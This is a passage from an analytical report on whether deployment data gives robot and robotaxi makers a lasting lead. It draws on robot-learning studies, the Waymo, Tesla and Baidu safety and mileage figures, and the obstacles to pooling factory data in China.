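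Success rates varied a lot between skills. AgiBot's data included 824 hours of wiping but 65 hours of sweeping, which involves similar movements. The main robot succeeded in 77% of its attempts at wiping and 3% of its attempts at sweeping. The data included 16 hours of work with zips, and neither robot succeeded with a zip in 240 attempts. Across 19 skills, ten times as many hours of data was associated with about seven times the odds of success.

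That comparison across skills probably exaggerates the benefit of extra hours, since the most recorded skills may also be the easiest. When AgiBot made the whole dataset a hundred times larger with roughly the same mix, the odds of success at wiping, pouring and passing objects rose by a factor of 4.5 to 9, compared with the factor of nearly 50 that the comparison would predict. The earlier training may also have reduced the gain from adding data.

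### Variety beats repetition

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, held the amount of data fixed and changed its variety. They drew three samples from AgiBot World, a dataset of more than a million recordings from one type of robot. Each sample was a tenth of the dataset's size. The first covered only a few settings, such as a particular kitchen counter. The second covered only the tasks most relevant to the test. The third included a tenth of the recordings of every task.

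The researchers trained a policy on each sample, then gave all three policies the same extra training on four jobs: wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich. The policies scored 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46 respectively, with partial credit for unfinished jobs. The policy trained on the most varied sample scored highest, even though 59% of that sample's recordings involved the skills the test needed, compared with 71% in the sample of relevant tasks. Variety of settings helped more than variety of skills when conditions changed.

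A policy may therefore learn less from a thousand robots that repeat one job in identical work cells than from a hundred robots in a hundred different shops. For China's humanoid programme, the number of workplaces could matter more than the headline target for robots. The quotas for provinces and cities alone would provide at least 200 settings.

### Why precise work needs so much data

A robot that has to fit parts together needs precision more than breadth. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how much data precision requires. They worked in simulation, where they could run tens of thousands of test attempts. In one task, a robot arm learned from demonstrations to push a square peg into a square hole, and the researchers varied the clearance from 10 mm down to 4 mm.

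At each clearance, the failure rate fell roughly as a power of the number of demonstrations N:

failure rate ∝ N^(−a)

The exponent a was 0.72 at 10 mm but only 0.19 at 4 mm. The table works out what their exponents imply.

| Clearance | Data needed to halve failures | Data needed to cut failures to a tenth | Failures with ten times a rival's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 2.6 times as much | 25 times | 19% of the rival's |
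| 7 mm | 3.3 times | 53 times | 26% |
| 5 mm | 7.2 times | 720 times | 45% |
| 4 mm | 38 times | 180,000 times | 65% |

The biggest numbers are extrapolations, since typical runs used between 200 and 2,000 demonstrations. They still show why a data lead can look small and last a long time. At 4 mm, a company with ten times its rival's data has about two-thirds as many failures, which is a modest gap. But to close it with data alone, the rival would need ten times as much data as it has.

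For a fixed success rate, Xu and colleagues found that the data requirement follows

log N = m / (P − c) + n

where P is the clearance, m and n are constants for that success rate, and c is the finest clearance the system can ever handle. For their standard setup, c was 2.35 mm. Suppose that tightening the clearance from 10 mm to 6 mm doubles the number of demonstrations needed. By this formula, going from 5 mm to 4 mm triples it, and going from 4 mm to 3 mm multiplies it by about 90. Below 2.35 mm, no number of demonstrations is enough.

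Engineers can move that limit without collecting more data. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised the limit to 3.85 mm, while changing the demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 mm. The original demonstrator, a computer script, made careful corrections at the edge of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. A replacement script pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the policy learned better from its successful attempts. During the careful corrections, the policy had trouble predicting the next movement from the images.

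So in precise work, a follower with a better camera or cleaner demonstrations may beat a leader with far more records. Beijing's example, plugging in battery connectors to within half a millimetre, requires more precision than any task in these simulations. But real robots don't have to learn such work purely by imitation, since engineers achieved high precision with hand-written control long before robots learned from data.

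### Sixteen robots that learned as they worked

These experiments used recordings that developers had already collected. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the feedback loop itself, using 16 two-armed AgiBot robots that ran a single shared policy. Some restocked groceries, which included opening a freezer and moving misplaced items. Others made tea, fruit juice or cocktails, or packed shoes into a box, tasks that each took three to five minutes.

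The team began with an existing policy from Physical Intelligence and trained it to imitate 337 hours of human demonstrations. It then averaged 0.76 across the eight tasks, where 1 is perfect. Next they trained it on 652.5 hours of data, which included the demonstrations, attempts by earlier policies, and 188 hours in which operators deliberately explored what could go wrong. The average rose to 0.88 before the fleet had collected any new data.

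The robots then worked for four hours and together produced about 60 hours of records. An operator could take over when a robot got into trouble, and the records included these corrections, along with a label of success or failure for each attempt. A central computer trained the policy on new and old records in roughly equal parts and kept sending updated versions to the robots. The average score rose to 0.95.

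The policy could learn from failures because a second model, called a critic, estimated how likely the robot was to finish the job from its current position. Training pushed the policy towards movements that raised the estimate. If a robot measures out the tea correctly and then spills the water, training with a critic can in principle reward the first step and penalise the second, whereas a policy trained only to imitate would learn little from the attempt.

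The 0.95 combines success rates on grocery tasks with partial-credit scores on longer jobs. The average grocery success rate rose from 84% to 97% with the stored data and to 99% with the live records. On the longer jobs, evaluators scored each step and gave half marks if it needed a second try or came out slightly wrong. Those scores rose from 0.68 to 0.79 with the stored data and to 0.91 with the live records, so the live records helped mostly on the longer jobs.

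The learning method mattered about as much as the new data. The same procedure ended at 0.88 with an older kind of critic. A method that learned from human corrections and successful attempts reached 0.85 with a similar amount of new data. Wang and colleagues didn't compare fleets of different sizes, so their results don't show how much a larger fleet would have gained.

The live stage was a short experiment with operators standing by, and no shop or café depended on the work. Like deployment data, the records include the robots' own mistakes, but real users did not decide what the robots would face. The dataset is also too small to protect anyone's lead, since a rival with 16 robots and the same method could collect 60 hours of data in an afternoon.

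Physical Intelligence's 2025 policy, π*0.6, learns from its own attempts in slower rounds. After each batch of attempts, a model estimates which movements made success more likely than expected. The policy then trains on both good and bad movements, labeled as such, and is given the "good" label when it runs. The company used it to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. It reported that the method more than doubled hourly output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved failures. Wang and colleagues adapted the method to their eight tasks and got 0.85 after two rounds of about 60 hours each, though they had an interest in their own method performing better.

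### A robot in a library

In *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*, Grannen, Pan and colleagues (2025) put a robot to work checking stock at Stanford's East Asia Library for two weeks. Five librarians need about nine months to check the whole stock, so the library does it only once every 10 to 15 years. The robot, an arm on a wheeled base, photographed the shelves, and a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, identified the books. Many labels were faded, damaged or partly hidden, and most titles were in Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

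The researchers used the library's catalogue to solve the labelling problem. They kept a photograph for training only if the model's list of books matched titles in the catalogue and came in roughly the right order. That left 5,019 of 8,232 photographs. Training on these raised the model's accuracy at identifying books from 32% to 72%. The model also got better at reading difficult text elsewhere, from 25% to 47% in English and from 31% to 38% in Chinese.

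Most of the improvement in identifying books came from the first hour and a half of scanning, or about 1,350 photographs. After that, accuracy levelled off well short of perfect. The test was small, with 71 photographs from ten shelves, and only the model that read the labels improved. The arm moved through preset heights, so the experiment gives little evidence about how a robot policy would learn, but it does show how quickly a system can adapt to a particular place.

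### Video of people and hand-held grippers

People do most of the jobs that developers want robots to learn, so recording them is an obvious substitute. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), mostly at Nvidia, collected 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by people working in homes, flower shops, repair shops, factories and many other places. Software estimated the position of each wrist and hand and converted it into joint angles for a robot hand. The researchers trained a policy to predict these movements, then trained it on robot demonstrations of each test task, usually only 100.

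The tests were hard. The robot had to separate one card from a tight deck, use tongs, unscrew bottle caps, roll up a shirt, and draw liquid into a syringe and inject it into another tube. With 1,000 hours of human video, the average score was 0.30, with partial credit. With 20,000 hours it was 0.71, or about 9.5 points per doubling, and there was no sign of levelling off. The researchers also measured how far the policy's predictions of human hand movements were from the real ones:

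error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

D is the amount of video, apparently in thousands of hours, since the formula would give a negative error at 20,000 hours if D were in hours. Each doubling of the amount of video cuts the error by about 0.002.

Video of people reduced the need for robot data but didn't remove it. In another test, Zheng and colleagues supplemented their large video collection with 50 hours of recordings of people and 4 hours of remotely steered robots, doing similar tabletop tasks in front of matching cameras. The policy then learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It succeeded 88% of the time at folding shirts and 55% of the time at unscrewing water bottles. Versions trained without the large video collection, or without the matched recordings, failed.

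Developers disagree about how much robots can learn from video. *UniWAM* (2026) combined about 5,000 hours of human video with 5,000 hours of robot recordings. It used the video to train the parts of its policy that interpret the scene and predict how it will change, but not the part that outputs movements, because hand positions estimated from video are imprecise. Zheng and colleagues did train on estimated movements, and their results got much worse when they used only wrist movements, without the fingers. Both teams reported that performance kept improving with more data.

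Hand-held grippers avoid part of the precision problem. A person does the job with a camera-equipped tool shaped like a robot's gripper, so the recorded movements are ones a robot could make. Generalist AI, an American start-up that uses such recordings, said in November 2025 that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of manipulation data. That is nine times the 30,000 hours in AgiBot's largest joint training run and more than the 200,000 hours that Ambi Robotics' machines have recorded, all of parcel sorting.

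A company can therefore collect a very large and varied dataset with hardly any robots deployed. A thousand deployed robots could record as many hours within weeks, but many hours of similar jobs wouldn't fully replace the varied data.

Cameras and grippers also change which countries have an advantage. A country can record skilled work without robots in its workshops, as long as workers agree to wear a camera or use an unfamiliar tool. China has plenty of factory workers, but so do other countries.

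### Simulation, and data from other robots

A simulator can run attempts around the clock without breaking anything, and it automatically records whether each one succeeded. Developers already use simulators to train many robots to walk. Handling objects is harder to simulate, because small errors in friction or in how a cloth bends can change the outcome. Roughly a third of UniWAM's robot recordings, about 1,600 hours, come from InternData-A1, a collection of simulated demonstrations.

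Policies can also be fragile even in simulation. In one standard test, developers train a policy on 50 demonstrations of each task in tidy simulated scenes, then test it in randomly altered ones. The success rate of one policy, StarVLA, fell from 47% to 3%. *GE-Act 2.0* reports a much smaller drop for its own policy, from 89% to 81%. Broad earlier training evidently helps, but AgiBot still describes the gap between simulation and reality as substantial and tests mainly on real robots.

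Data from one type of robot can also substitute for data from another. AgiBot's second robot improved from 13% to 31% even though it supplied little of the data. It reached 20% success at flipping objects with only 1.2 hours of its own recordings of that skill. Zheng and colleagues found that their human video helped a Unitree robot with three-fingered hands once they added some recordings from that robot.

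Shi and colleagues questioned whether a policy needs to see many kinds of robot at all. They compared a policy trained only on AgiBot's G1 with one trained on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection from 22 types of robot. When they adapted both to a different robot, the G1 policy improved faster with extra data, even though Open X-Embodiment included that robot. They conclude that consistent, high-quality recordings can make up for a lack of variety in hardware, but not that one type of robot is always better.

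This lets a leader redesign its robot without discarding all the data the old one recorded. It also lets a follower start with someone else's recordings, if it can get them, and collect only a little data on its own robot.

### China's training centres

Chinese robot makers and local governments have built training centres to produce robot data in bulk. Operators control robots in mock kitchens, shops and production lines, repeating each task many times. AgiBot recorded its AgiBot World dataset this way, using skilled operators and a standard set of cameras. These recordings are a substitute for deployment data, unlike the recordings from real workplaces in the national programme of June 2026.

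A training centre can choose tasks that the dataset lacks, put the objects in new positions and discard bad recordings. If AgiBot wants more than 16 hours of recordings of zips, it can assign operators to zips next week, whereas a warehouse robot will handle zips only if a customer needs it to.

Quality is harder to control. Shi and colleagues, several of whom work at AgiBot, found that operators perform the same movement at different speeds, partly from habit and partly by chance. A policy trained on all their recordings gets conflicting examples of how fast to move. When the researchers corrected for this, performance improved by 15%, as much as it would have with 2.5 times the data. A centre that hires more operators without addressing the problem could pay for many recordings that add little.

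Pooling data from several sources introduces further faults. Before training, the *UniWAM* team had to screen robot recordings for black or blurred images, long stretches without movement, and sudden jumps that no real arm could make. In some recordings, commands and measured positions didn't line up in time, and datasets differed in which direction they counted as forward. Shi and colleagues note that OpenVLA, an earlier policy, performed better after its developers removed an entire public dataset from the training mix. Ten centres with incompatible robots and file formats won't provide ten times as much useful data as one.

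Deployment doesn't avoid all these problems. A working robot's camera can be dirty and its clock can be wrong. But a policy that controls its own robot doesn't have an operator's habits, and the job shows whether its movements were good enough.

### What deployment adds

Rare failures are the strongest reason to want data from real work. Suppose a certain kind of torn parcel turns up once in a million picks, and a policy needs 100 examples of it. Amazon's Robin fleet, which handles up to 5 million parcels a day, could collect them in 20 days. Sixteen robots in a test centre, each making a pick every ten seconds for 20 hours a day, would need almost two and a half years, even with a perfectly realistic supply of parcels.

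A test centre can shorten this by tearing parcels on purpose. Wang and colleagues' operators spent 188 hours exploring failures to try to do the same. Staging works only for failures somebody has thought of, so a large fleet's remaining advantage is in finding failures nobody expected. But once engineers understand a new failure, they may need only a few examples from the field before they can stage or simulate the rest.

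Substitutes also often miss local conditions, such as one library's faded labels or one factory's lighting. A system usually needs little data to adapt to them, about 1,350 photographs in the library's case. Needing local data gives an advantage to whoever is already on the site, but little advantage to the largest fleet, because data from even a thousand other sites doesn't capture one site's peculiarities.

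AgiBot's design could reduce the human effort needed to use records from real work. The part of GE-Act 2.0 that works out movements can learn from failed attempts and from recordings with no instructions or success labels, which people would otherwise have to sort. AgiBot included some of these records in its training, but its comparison by hours doesn't isolate their contribution.

How much data a robot needs to become reliable enough for customers depends heavily on how quickly failures fall as data grows. As a rough illustration, take Wang and colleagues' 712 hours of stored and live records, and treat their score of 0.95 as a 5% failure rate. To meet Nomagic's standard of 99.9% reliability, failures would have to fall fiftyfold. If they fell as quickly with added data as they did for Xu and colleagues' peg at 10 mm, that would take about 230 times as much data, or 163,000 hours. A thousand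 robots working 20 hours a day could collect it in eight days, and a follower with a hundred robots would need less than three months.

If failures instead fell as slowly as they did at 5 mm, the same improvement would take about 71,000 times as much data. The thousand robots would need seven years and the hundred robots 70. Even then, a rival might catch the leader, because someone is likely to invent a better camera, gripper or training method within seven years. These exponents come from simulations with pegs, and nobody has published comparable figures for robots in commercial use.

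## Driverless cars: whether the largest fleet produced the best driver

Tesla has the larger fleet, but Waymo leads in driverless travel. Tesla has sold more than 10 million cars, and customers' cars supply it with far more driving data than Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, could collect from its own robotaxis. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety page. Tesla's had driven only about 380,000 by late July, as Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. If the largest fleet produced the best driver, Tesla should have led for years.

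### The fleets in late 2026

Tesla has expanded quickly since then. The table also includes Baidu, whose Apollo Go is a large Chinese robotaxi service.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total robotaxi miles | 271 million by the end of June | 10 million by 2 December | 242 million by the end of October |
| Recent miles per week | 3.9 million (April to June) | 1.6 million (early December) | 1.6 million (July to September) |
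| Where | 13 to 15 American metropolitan areas | Mostly Texas and Florida | 30 cities in China and abroad |

Only Waymo's total definitely excludes trips with a person ready to take over. Baidu's total, reported in 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026), is for "autonomous" driving, which may include supervised trips. Kothari points out the same ambiguity in Tesla's total in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. But Tesla had driven about 2 million driverless miles by the end of September, and its daily mileage nearly tripled between mid-October and early December, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). Growth that fast could have produced 10 million driverless miles by December.

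In October Elon Musk said that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", because Tesla had driven 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in a week and Waymo 406,000. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, notes that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's weekly average for the spring. Waymo's nationwide weekly average that spring was seven times Tesla's best week. By December Tesla's pace had reached about two-fifths of that nationwide average. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week.

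Tesla's much larger source of data is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), software that drives a customer's car while the customer watches the road. It had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). Customers have driven about 100 million miles with it in Europe alone. If every subscriber used it for ten miles a day, together they would match Waymo's 271 million miles in 16 days.

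### What a mile of driving teaches

Tesla can't upload all the video its customers' cars record. If each subscriber drove for half an hour a day and the car's cameras produced 10 megabytes of compressed video a second, the fleet would produce about 31 million gigabytes a day. Each car therefore has to select short clips to upload, for instance when the driver brakes hard or takes over. A company that parks its robotaxis in its own depots can copy much more data from each car, so Tesla's advantage in usable records is smaller than its advantage in miles.

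Waymo and Tesla also collect different kinds of data. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, while Tesla relies on cameras. Tesla's customers provide corrections when they take over, but these are hard to interpret because a driver may have prevented a crash or just wanted a different parking space. As when a monitor halts a robot, nobody finds out what the car would have done next.

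A model learns little from most miles because they resemble miles already in its training data. The useful data comes from failures, and Tesla had plenty. Fortune (2025) reported that a volunteer tracker found in mid-2025 that drivers had to make a critical intervention about once every 340 miles. At that rate, 1.74 million subscribers driving ten miles a day would produce about 51,000 critical interventions daily. A fleet a hundredth of the size would still produce about 500 a day, probably more than engineers could examine one by one.

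A huge fleet becomes more useful once failures are rare. Waymo's cars are involved in an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, or two or three times a week at the rate they were driving in the spring. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 10 million miles, Waymo would need about five years at that rate to record 100 examples. Tesla's subscribers, driving ten miles a day each, could record as many in two months if their cars detected the situation and saved the clip.

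### Waymo's scaling study

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how Waymo's driving models improve as they grow. The models used five seconds of traffic history to predict where the car and other road users would go over the next 11 seconds. The training data covered 5.6 million miles and 447,000 hours, all driven by Waymo's safety drivers rather than its software. The study therefore measures the value of human demonstrations, which are a substitute for deployment data.

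They trained 84 models, with up to 118 million parameters, on seven budgets of computing power. The lowest prediction error at each budget followed

error = a × C^b + E

where C is computing power, a and b are fitted constants (b is negative), and E is a level of error that would remain however much computing power Waymo added. The researchers suspect that E partly reflects their limited dataset and the simplified description of each scene that the models received. If so, more data or richer sensor inputs could lower it.

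They also estimated how best to divide extra computing power between a larger model and more data:

best model size ∝ C^0.63

best number of training examples ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computing power, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as much data. A company with ten times the data would need about 190 times the computing power to keep model size and data in the best balance (100 to 430 times within the study's margin of error). It could train a model of the same size on all the data with about ten times the computing power, but a larger model trained on less data would make better use of that computing power. By these estimates, lack of computing power could limit a company with Tesla's mileage long before lack of driving data did.

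Another result points to a larger role for data. For the same computing power, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model and trains on correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most recorded driving is uneventful, like going straight, so a model needs many examples to see less common manoeuvres. Choosing harder examples might reduce the amount needed. The researchers cite an earlier study, based on 30,000 hours of driving, in which including more examples of rare situations led to large gains.

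Lower prediction error also led to better driving in a simulator. Models with lower error failed fewer 30-second scenarios, where failure meant causing a collision or making much more or less progress than a human driver had. But Baniodeh and colleagues increased model size, data and computing power together, so the results don't show what more data alone would achieve.

A car can also learn by watching other drivers. When researchers left the Waymo car's own movements out of training, ten miles of observing other road users improved the model as much as two to three miles of demonstrations. A small fleet with good sensors can therefore learn from many more drivers than its own.

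### Safety records and closed freeway lanes

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. Its cars were involved in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while average drivers would have had about 58. This is Waymo's own analysis, but it uses legally required crash reports that outsiders can download. The human average includes drunk drivers, and none of the cities studied gets much snow.

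Waymo's crash rate has fallen as its mileage has grown. In its first 71 million driverless miles, it had 34 crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, or 0.48 per million miles. It had about 46 more in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The human benchmark barely changed, so easier streets probably don't explain the fall. Deployment data may have contributed, but so may new hardware, better methods or a change in which crashes Waymo counts.

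These figures are also of little use for judging freeway driving, because the human crash rates come from surface streets. On 11 November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It also issued recalls (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

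Construction zones are common enough that a fleet doesn't have to be huge to encounter them. The dataset in the scaling study already included construction zones, road closures and freeway driving. Waymo may have had too few examples of closed freeway lanes in particular, or it may have had enough and its software handled them badly.

Tesla's safety record is harder to judge. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to February, most of them driven with a safety monitor on board. It compares this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. That comparison is unfair to Tesla, since robotaxi companies must report minor bumps that human drivers never report to the police. But Tesla, unlike Waymo, redacts its descriptions of crashes.

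Tesla's claim in July of "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 driverless miles is also weak evidence, because average human drivers in Austin would drive that far without an injury crash nearly three times in ten. Ten million miles would be much more informative. Over that distance, a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about seven injury crashes, while average human drivers would have about 38.

David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Tech Brew (2026), cautioned that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. That doubt remains reasonable for Tesla, but it is hard to sustain for Waymo on the surface streets it serves, where its rate of injury crashes is much lower than that of human drivers.

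### From one city or country to another

Waymo's crash figures don't show that it does worst in the cities where it has driven least, as we would expect if a robotaxi had to learn each city from scratch.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
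| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Austin has the lowest crash rate, though Waymo has driven less than a quarter as many miles there as in Phoenix. This suggests that what Waymo learns in one city helps it a lot in others. But Waymo decides when a city is ready for driverless rides, so poor performance in a new city might delay the launch instead of causing crashes.

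Baidu's record provides some evidence on whether driving experience in one country helps in another. 杨 reports that the company runs a commercial driverless service in Dubai, where it doubled its fleet in the third quarter of 2026. It is still testing in London and Hong Kong, despite having driven more than 390 million kilometres in all. Traffic keeps to the right in Dubai, as in mainland China, but to the left in London and Hong Kong. That might make Baidu's experience less useful in those two cities, but local permits could equally explain why it is still testing there.

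Baidu is also trying to use simulation in place of some foreign driving. Its Apollo World model simulates road environments and is training the fleet for use around the world, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in November that robotaxis had a safety record about ten times better than human drivers', according to 凤凰网科技's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026). Without crash counts like Waymo's, that claim doesn't show whether Baidu's cars drive as well abroad as at home, or how they compare with Waymo's.

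### Why Waymo got ahead

Waymo credits its sensors and approach. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) begins by arguing that a driverless car needs several types of sensor, whereas Tesla maintains that cameras are enough. Both companies are defending products they have already built. Still, Waymo's position is consistent with the peg-and-hole experiments, in which a better camera view could produce gains that more demonstrations couldn't. Lidar similarly measures distances that a camera-based system has to learn to estimate.

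Waymo also calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit", which Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* interprets as a criticism of Tesla. Waymo's claim looks less convincing now than it did in August, because in September volunteers logged 170 Tesla rides in Austin over two weeks, all without a safety monitor, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. However, a passenger filmed one of the cars driving through a line of plastic bollards. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that relying on a single AI system for the whole task adds risk (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Tesla's crash record over the next year should help test this.

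Maps and service boundaries reduce how much a robotaxi has to learn. The models in Waymo's study received the road layout as an input, so they didn't have to work it out from images. A company that serves only part of a city can also test those streets thoroughly before it removes the driver. Tesla's customers use its software on a much wider range of roads, which gives Tesla more varied data but also a harder problem.

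Mileage also reflects how much risk a company and its regulators accept. Electrek reported that when a Texas permit law took effect in May 2026, Tesla certified its own cars as ready and obtained authorisation for 42, while Waymo had 577 authorised. Only 14 of Tesla's cars were running without a monitor at the time. By December Tesla had more than 1,300 robotaxis, most of them in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states. Its software may have improved greatly in those six months, or the company may have become more willing to use it.

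Nobody can isolate the effect of data because the three companies differ in all these other ways too. Tesla's enormous customer fleet didn't put it ahead, which refutes the simplest version of the deployment argument. But the data may still have helped. Tesla's rapid growth in 2026 might be the delayed result of all those miles, and Waymo might have improved faster if it had also had them.

Waymo had to build a car that could manage without a driver before it could collect any driverless miles. Those miles therefore can't explain how it got ahead, though they may well have helped it improve since. A defender of the deployment argument could still argue that driverless miles are a better measure than supervised ones and that Waymo leads because it has the most of them, but this would not account for its early progress. Waymo needed ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles on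 public roads and about one more year to reach 20 million, which it announced in early 2020. It has counted its driverless miles only from that year.

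## Factories: whether operating data can be pooled and used

Tesla can collect clips from every car it sells because it makes the cars and writes their software. Factories are harder to learn from because their machines come from many suppliers, their owners may not want outsiders to see the records, and many of the records have nothing to do with how a general-purpose robot should move. Since China's biggest advantage in deployment is in factories, the case for a lasting Chinese lead depends heavily on what AI developers can do with these records.

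### What factories record

Machines log readings such as temperature, vibration and motor current, which can help predict breakdowns. A worn bearing vibrates differently from a new one, so a model trained on enough failures can detect the wear, and engineers can replace the bearing before it stops the line.

A single factory has few failures. If bearings last five years on average, a factory with 20 of them will have about four failures a year, while a thousand such factories will have about 4,000. Good maintenance makes failure data even scarcer. If technicians replace every bearing after three years, the log records the replacement dates but not when the old bearings would have failed.

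A model also needs to be very accurate to be useful. If it checks each of the 20 bearings once a week, catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks, it will give about ten false alarms a year and three or four correct ones. Data from a thousand factories might make it much better at predicting bearing failures, but that wouldn't help a robot with an unrelated task such as folding a shirt.

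Factories also photograph their products so that a model can look for scratches, cracks or missing screws. Most of the pictures show no defects. If a line makes 10,000 parts a day and one in a thousand is defective, the factory gets about ten pictures of defects a day. A type of crack that occurs once in a million parts turns up about once every 100 days.

Luong's main factory example, the plant in Guangdong that cut repair rates by 20%, uses this kind of inspection. The figures come from Huawei's *5G-A Powers All-Scenario IoT to Enable Intelligent Connections for All* (2025), a summary of a speech by the marketing chief of its wireless business. Huawei sells networks that connect such cameras, and the summary doesn't name the factory or give the earlier repair rate. The saving is also modest, at just over a million yuan a year. That would pay for about 12 workers at the annual labour cost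 of 80,000 yuan per worker that MERICS cites from a Chinese brokerage. A competitor that bought similar cameras could probably save as much.

Conventional robot arms record their own movements but little about their surroundings, which makes their data less than ideal for training other robots. *Physical AI*, a primer by John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (not the Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph of the same title), says that a typical industrial arm has position sensors in its joints but "limited external sensing", and that a camera is an optional extra.

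Suppose a robot arm with six joints makes the same ten-second weld 2,000 times a day and records each joint's position 100 times a second. Each weld produces 6,000 numbers, so the arm records 12 million a day. Almost all of them repeat the first 6,000, which only repeat the path an engineer programmed.

A general robot policy has to learn how movements should change when the scene changes. If a robot arm welds car frames that always arrive in the same place, the correct movement is always the same, and a model can predict it perfectly without using the camera image. The model learns nothing about what to do if a frame is crooked, and adding data from another thousand arms that make the same weld doesn't help.

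Scripted movements can still be useful for training if the robot also records what it sees. Xu and colleagues trained their peg-inserting policy on scripted demonstrations, each paired with camera images. Factories could add cameras and force sensors to arms whose work varies, such as those that pick mixed parts from a bin. The welding arm's log is more useful for maintenance, since a motor that draws more current than usual may have a worn gearbox.

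### Why one factory's data may not help another

Process data can reveal trade secrets. A furnace log shows temperatures that a company may have spent years working out, and competitors could copy them. A count of finished parts shows how busy the company is, which customers could use to bargain over prices. The company with the best process risks the most by sharing its data, even though others would learn the most from it.

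Even companies willing to pool their data may have incompatible records. One factory might log motor current every millisecond while another stores only an hourly average, and nobody can recover the lost detail from the average. The same error code might mean a jammed feeder on one machine and an overheated motor on another. VerWey finds that robot components are also largely non-standardised, because each robotics company pursues its own approach.

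Many records also lack labels. A log may show that a machine stopped at 10:14, but not whether a part broke or the operator went to fetch more material. Inspection pictures need to be labeled by someone who knows which scratches matter. A mark that would ruin a car door may be harmless on a bracket hidden inside it, so two factories can correctly label the same scratch differently.

A model tuned to one production line may fail on the next. If it learned from pictures of dull metal, it might mistake the glare on a polished part for a scratch. Moving a lamp or introducing a new product could cause the same problem on the original line. Training on pictures from many factories should make a model less sensitive to differences in lighting. But each new line would probably still need some pictures of its own, and a small company can collect those as well as a large one.

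Amazon avoids most of these obstacles with its Robin arms because it runs the warehouses itself and the arms all do the same job and log the same kinds of data. A developer trying to combine records from a hundred independent factories would face all of these obstacles.

Machine manufacturers are often best placed to pool factory data, because their machines record the same things in the same format wherever they are. They still need each factory's permission. The EU's Data Act, for example, requires German machine makers to get it.

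Robots used in Chinese factories may come from foreign manufacturers. MERICS finds that the Swiss-Swedish company ABB and Japan's FANUC still dominate the high end of the industrial robot market. These companies could combine operating data from China with data from Germany, Japan and the United States if their customers and the law allowed it.

Chinese law doesn't rule this out. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, reports that data can generally leave the country if it contains neither personal information nor "important data", though the definition of important data remains ambiguous. It also describes a mechanism China and the EU have set up to ease transfers of non-personal industrial data, including data from the car industry.

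### What China has done about scattered data

Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered" in the *People's Daily* in 2025. He was writing about large AI models in general, and Luong reports that he considered this fragmentation a leading bottleneck for Chinese models. *Study on constraints and policy responses for production and circulation* (Lin, 2025), published in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*, likewise describes the country's AI training data as insufficient, low in quality and scattered. Lin blames commercial practices, regulation and the limited use of public data.

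China's leaders have worked on this problem for years. In 2020 they named data a factor of production, and in 2022 the "Data Twenty Measures" split the ownership of data into separate rights. Jernite and colleagues explain that one organisation can hold the underlying data while another has the right to process it and a third sells the resulting product. A factory could in principle let a developer train on its logs without giving them up. In 2023 the government created the National Data Administration to coordinate the sharing and use of data.

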